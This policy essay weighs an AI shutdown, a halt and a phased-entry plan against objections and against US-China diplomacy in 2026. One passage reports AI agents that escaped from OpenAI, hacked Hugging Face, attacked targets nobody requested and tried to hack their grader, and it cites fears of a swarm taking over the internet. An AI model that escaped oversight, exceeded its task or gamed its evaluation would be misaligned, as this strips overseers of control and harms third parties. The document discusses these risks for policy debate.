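Lists of precedents can mislead because of how people choose the cases. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) and Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collect cases of technological restraint to dispute the idea that progress can't be stopped. Such collections are useful but tend to leave out failures. In 1899 the great powers signed a declaration at The Hague against shells that spread poisonous gas, but by 1915 they were using gas on a large scale. In the 1930s they agreed that submarines must not sink merchant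 ships without first getting the crews to safety, but they abandoned the rule soon after the Second World War began.

An opposite bias also arises because a technology that people quietly decided not to develop may leave hardly any record, so historians can miss successful restraint. Some apparent successes involve technologies that few people wanted. A fairer test would start with technologies that several rivals wanted and could build, then count how often an agreement held. Nobody has a complete list of those, but the ones in the table suggest that governments find it easier to limit how a valuable technology spreads, or where people may use it, than to stop its development.

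The cases also differ in how much failure each restraint could withstand. The norm against editing embryos survived the birth of three edited babies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained useful after North Korea left it. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme ended without a war. An AI halt may have much less room for error, because its supporters believe one successful covert project could cause a global catastrophe.

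## Why a full shutdown is judged implausible, and whether the same reasons defeat a phased entry

People who think the world won't stop AI development usually give some mix of five reasons. They have a ban in mind, but several also count against a phased entry. The table gives rough judgements of how strong each reason is against each proposal.

| Reason | Full shutdown | Halt | Phased entry |
|---|---|---|---|
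| Rivals would carry on | Very strong | Strong | Strong against an open breach, weaker against a small secret project |
| The money and military value are too great | Very strong | Strong | Medium for money, strong for military value |
| The recipe is simple and spreading | Medium while chips are scarce | Strong after some years | Weak at first, strong if the schedule slips |
| A ban has no natural end | Very strong | Strong | Medium |
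| No government wants it | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |

### Rivals would carry on

Dario Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because he thought AI was too valuable and saw no way to enforce a deal.

That is a good argument against one side stopping alone, but MIRI's agreement and Plan A both begin with the United States and China stopping together. So the relevant question is how much a country could gain by breaking its word.

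A small covert project could gain most under a full shutdown, because nobody else would have the chips to respond quickly. Under a halt, it would advance while others paused, but they would keep their chips and staff and could restart. It could gain least under a phased entry, since the legal companies would keep improving too.

A phased entry would offer little extra protection against an open breach, in which China or the United States threw out the inspectors and used its own declared data centres. A breach in the later years of a phased entry would be more dangerous than one under a halt, since the country would start from better models and more chips.

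### The money and the military value

President Trump is the most important person to hold this view. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. That week, news of a leaked prospectus showed that Anthropic hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

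Investors pay such prices because they expect much better models. A halt would therefore destroy much of the companies' value, even though they would keep most of their current earnings. If the 40% of the American stock market tied to AI lost half its value, the whole market would fall by a fifth. A full shutdown would be worse, because it would also remove products that people already use and pay for.

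The financial objection to a shutdown is weaker against a phased entry, since companies could sell a better model every year. Shareholders in the leading companies would still give up a chance to dominate the market, because their rivals would catch up under Plan A, but they would get a share of a larger market in return.

The answer on military value is much weaker. A government that wants to be stronger than its rival gains nothing from a schedule that keeps them level. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anyone who believes this will object to Plan A nearly as much as to a halt. The best reply is that a lead in AI is no use to a country that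 can't control the AI, but that persuades only people who already take loss of control seriously.

### A simple recipe that spreads

In his January essay, Amodei also called the formula for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and thought it could almost emerge by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. If so, a ban would be hard to enforce because it would have to suppress simple knowledge.

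But the recipe needs enormous amounts of compute, which governments can limit. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a 13.5-fold increase in compute each year. If governments froze the size of training runs, only the threefold gain from better methods would remain, and progress that would have taken five years would take about 12. With Epoch AI's more recent best guess of a tenfold yearly gain from methods, it would take a little over eight.

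So a freeze would gain three to seven years in this example. The true figure could be higher, because a research ban and a shortage of compute would slow the search for better methods, or lower, because AI systems now do some of the searching. Either way, a permanent ban looks hopeless because the recipe is simple, but it doesn't follow that a ten-year ban is hopeless too.

A full shutdown that destroyed the chips would last longer at first, since people would know the training methods but have no hardware to run them on. Those methods spread fastest under a phased entry, because Plan A makes companies publish them. Plan A relies on finishing before a small cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. If alignment took until 2060 instead of 2040, the plan would face the same problem as a halt, with better methods in circulation and far more chips in the world.

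### A ban without an end

The AI Futures Project objects to Plan S, its own version of a halt, because it thinks even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It gives the Plan A deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or becoming much weaker by 2040, 11 years after the deal begins, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. At the same yearly risk, a halt would have a 28% chance of lasting 20 years and a 15% chance of lasting 30, and a full shutdown meant to be permanent would be certain to fail eventually.

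A constant risk is only a convenient assumption. Some agreements get stronger once countries have organised their laws and industries around them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. A halt on AI might get weaker as better methods accumulate, but there are too few examples to know.

A phased entry looks better here because it has a schedule, but that helps only if the safety research succeeds roughly on time. The 2040 date is a target, and if alignment remained unsolved by then, the pause would in effect become a halt, with expert-level models in use everywhere. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone also would not see a plan that reliably ends in superintelligence as an improvement on a ban that might fail.

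### Amodei's change of mind

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he published an essay saying companies must slow down. People on both sides have reason to quote him, so we should specify what he changed his mind about.

Amodei's view of the danger changed first. In June he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had shown that AI could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

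By September Amodei had two more reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The agents that escaped from OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face had also alarmed him. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

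All of this is about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it is improving, and none of it rebuts his own point from January that authoritarian countries would keep going, which he still seems to believe. In May Anthropic insisted that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid wasting their advantage in compute. In his September plan he asks democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only "to the extent this is possible", and he promises that the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing.

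He avoids contradicting himself mostly by asking for less than a full shutdown. The January essay had already allowed for slightly slower development if democracies denied chips to authoritarian countries and used the resulting lead to be careful. He now proposes an extra year or two, which is a larger version of the same idea, but the lead may not be long enough to cover it all. In Gan's main example, a leader that is six months ahead can stop for 12 months before its rival catches up, so the first year of delay might be possible without China's participation, but the second probably would not be.

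Amodei therefore still does not support a halt, and his three steps are much looser than Plan A. But campaigners can fairly say that greater fear led a well-informed person to go from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to calling a slowdown necessary in eight months, even though he kept nearly all his beliefs about geopolitics.

The Toda Peace Institute has a different criticism of his coalition of democracies. It argues that a loss of control would also affect countries outside the coalition, and that leaving out much of the world would weaken both verification and legitimacy. This criticism holds for any agreement that has to last, but it matters less for the first year or two, because few of the excluded countries apart from China could build a frontier model.

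### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt or a phased entry. They have begun to talk about AI risks, but the results fall far short of limits on AI development.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that the US and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

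The two governments don't seem to use the same name for the subject. The White House announced that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). The difference could cause real problems. In official American usage "super intelligence" now covers all AI, so officials in Washington might read a treaty against superintelligence as applying even to chatbots.

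Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had agreed to the incident channel in September but said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

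Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

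Bessent did announce one result, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be allowed to take major military actions without a human involved. This limits how armies use AI but not how capable it becomes, so an army could comply while its suppliers trained models as fast as they liked. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

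The competition continued that same week. On the Monday before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne also reports that Bessent thinks China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the arguments over chips and export controls remained unsettled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

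The talks could still become useful. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use them to write joint guidelines with China on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither government would have to accept a limit before this work began, and both a halt and a phased entry would need the guidelines and verification methods.

China sounds keener on rules than the United States does. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

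The essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never heard of the danger, but it is not an offer to stop. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering two months earlier. The United States could test how serious China is by proposing a specific measure, such as declarations of large data centres, but it has shown no sign of doing so.

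### The White House accord

At home, the American government chose voluntary promises. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. Basu reports that it sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including independent board oversight and outside evaluation, and refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations.

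The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He also supported a rapid expansion of data centres on the same occasion.

Reuters reported on 3 December that, under the accord, the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards.

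The accord leaves out almost everything in the proposals for restraint, including any limit on training or on the pace of progress. Its use of outside auditors resembles Amodei's first step, and with enough access the auditors could later check compliance with a real limit. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and replied to the calls for pacing that companies are free to slow down on their own. He is right about the law, and even the subscribers who are suing the companies accept this. But the companies complain that slowing down alone hands the lead to a rival, and legal permission to do so doesn't prevent that.

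Some governments want more, such as Singapore, which has proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. Without the United States and China, such a convention could prepare definitions and inspection methods but could not slow frontier AI development much.

The fifth reason is correct for now, and it counts against a phased entry as well as a ban. It is also the reason most likely to stop applying. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Plan A's deal comes in 2029, so his successor would negotiate it.

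### Public opinion

American voters are more worried than their government. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. A September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

These figures show that the wish for restraint isn't fringe, but they don't show support for any of the plans in this debate. It is easy to say that slower would be good, and neither question mentioned a fall in share prices, Chinese inspectors in American data centres or a treaty that might last for decades. Support for a halt would probably be lower once opponents had publicised those consequences, though it could be higher after an accident.

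It is also unclear how many people would change their vote over AI. The companies' side is small but cares a great deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Public feeling may have most effect on data centres, because people who have never thought about superintelligence object to their electricity bills. Local opposition can delay a data centre, and enough of it would slow AI a little without any agreement. But it would push some construction abroad, perhaps to places harder for inspectors to reach.

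### Easier to agree to, harder to police

A phased entry is easier to support than a halt. Companies keep growing, China can catch up, and smaller countries receive income and data centres. Supporters do not have to believe that the world should give up AGI. A government that is only moderately worried might accept a phased entry but refuse a halt.

Plan A is harder to negotiate than a halt, though, because governments have more to settle. A halt needs a limit on training, a register of chips and a rule about research. Plan A needs most of that, plus a ceiling that everyone can measure, a procedure for raising it, a cap on robots, and agreement on how to divide the world's compute and where to put each country's data centres. The cloning talks at the United Nations failed because governments disagreed on one related question, and Plan A would give them several such questions.

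The parties would also have to agree repeatedly. Suppose the ceiling goes up once a year from 2030 to 2035, and each time there is a 90% chance that the United States and China agree on the new level. The chance that they agree all six times is 53%. A deadlock need not end the deal, because the old ceiling could stay in place, but the country that wanted to go faster would then be bound by a halt it had never agreed to.

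A phased entry is harder to police than a full shutdown, because inspectors have to judge legal frontier runs as well as look for illegal ones. The difference shrinks once existing models can do AI research, since a shutdown then needs close monitoring too.

Governments probably wouldn't sign an agreement to halt AI development. They would be more likely to sign one for a phased entry, but it could then fail in more ways. Plan A tries to address this by starting with a crude stop and adding finer checks later. That is sensible, but governments would first have to accept something very like the halt that people call implausible.

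### The odds for Plan A

Most of Plan A's authors accept that the deal is unlikely, and their estimates range from 3% to 15%. If those are the chances of the deal being made, and it then has an even chance of remaining strong until 2040, the chance of both is 1.5% to 7.5%.

Critics of its politics think even this underestimates the hard part. Friedman argues that the ability to count chips doesn't make governments willing to allow it. The scenario also assumes that the American government chooses wisely throughout, but in the autumn of 2026 the real one was moving in the opposite direction. Plan A would have American companies publish their methods, but Bessent wants them to protect their lead. The plan would also have China build data centres in Canada, but the Commerce Department has just made it harder for Chinese companies even to rent computing power abroad.

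The authors can reply that a plan with a small chance of success can still be worth pursuing. By Eli Lifland's rough estimates, an AI takeover is 47 percentage points less likely under Plan A than in a race. A campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would then lower the chance of a takeover by almost half a point, a large benefit for one campaign.

The same calculation also supports more modest measures. If the same effort could raise the chance of passing a domestic limit on research compute by five points, and that limit lowered the risk by only ten points, the effort would be worth slightly more. Low odds are therefore a poor reason to dismiss Plan A, though they do favor working on the parts that one country can do alone. These figures are too rough to support much more than that.

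### How an implausible agreement could become plausible

Supporters of a halt have two replies. The first is that political will can appear suddenly after a disaster. An AI system that shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries might build more support for a halt in a week than years of campaigning. The MIRI team wrote its agreement in advance for this reason.

This is plausible but not something to rely on. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small warning, and within ten weeks it had helped produce Amodei's essay and the accord, but no limits. A larger accident might lead each government to blame the other's AI, or to take over its own companies and race harder. The calls for action could also fade before anyone was ready to inspect a data centre.

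A phased entry seems more plausible than a halt while people are calm, but a disaster could reverse that within days. Frightened governments would want something they could order immediately, such as stopping all large training runs, and would have no patience for negotiating ceilings and robot caps.

The second reply is that calling an agreement implausible helps make it implausible. Suppose 60 senators privately favour a treaty, but each will say so only if they expect at least 20 others to. If they all read that a treaty is unrealistic, all 60 stay quiet, and their silence seems to confirm what they read. If 21 of them learned one another's positions, they would speak up, and the rest could safely follow. Governments and companies face the same difficulty when each would slow down if it expected the others to. This may be part of why three other AI leaders publicly agreed with Amodei on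 the day he called for pacing, after years in which nearly all of them had treated slowing down as impossible.

This argument applies only to people who want restraint and think they are alone. It would not persuade someone who opposes restraint on its merits, as Trump appears to, or a government that expects to win the race. Optimism also would not make hidden computing clusters easier to find. But experts who are asked whether a treaty is realistic should distinguish what they think governments would do today from what they think governments would do if they knew how many others were willing, because a government that would refuse today might agree if it knew.
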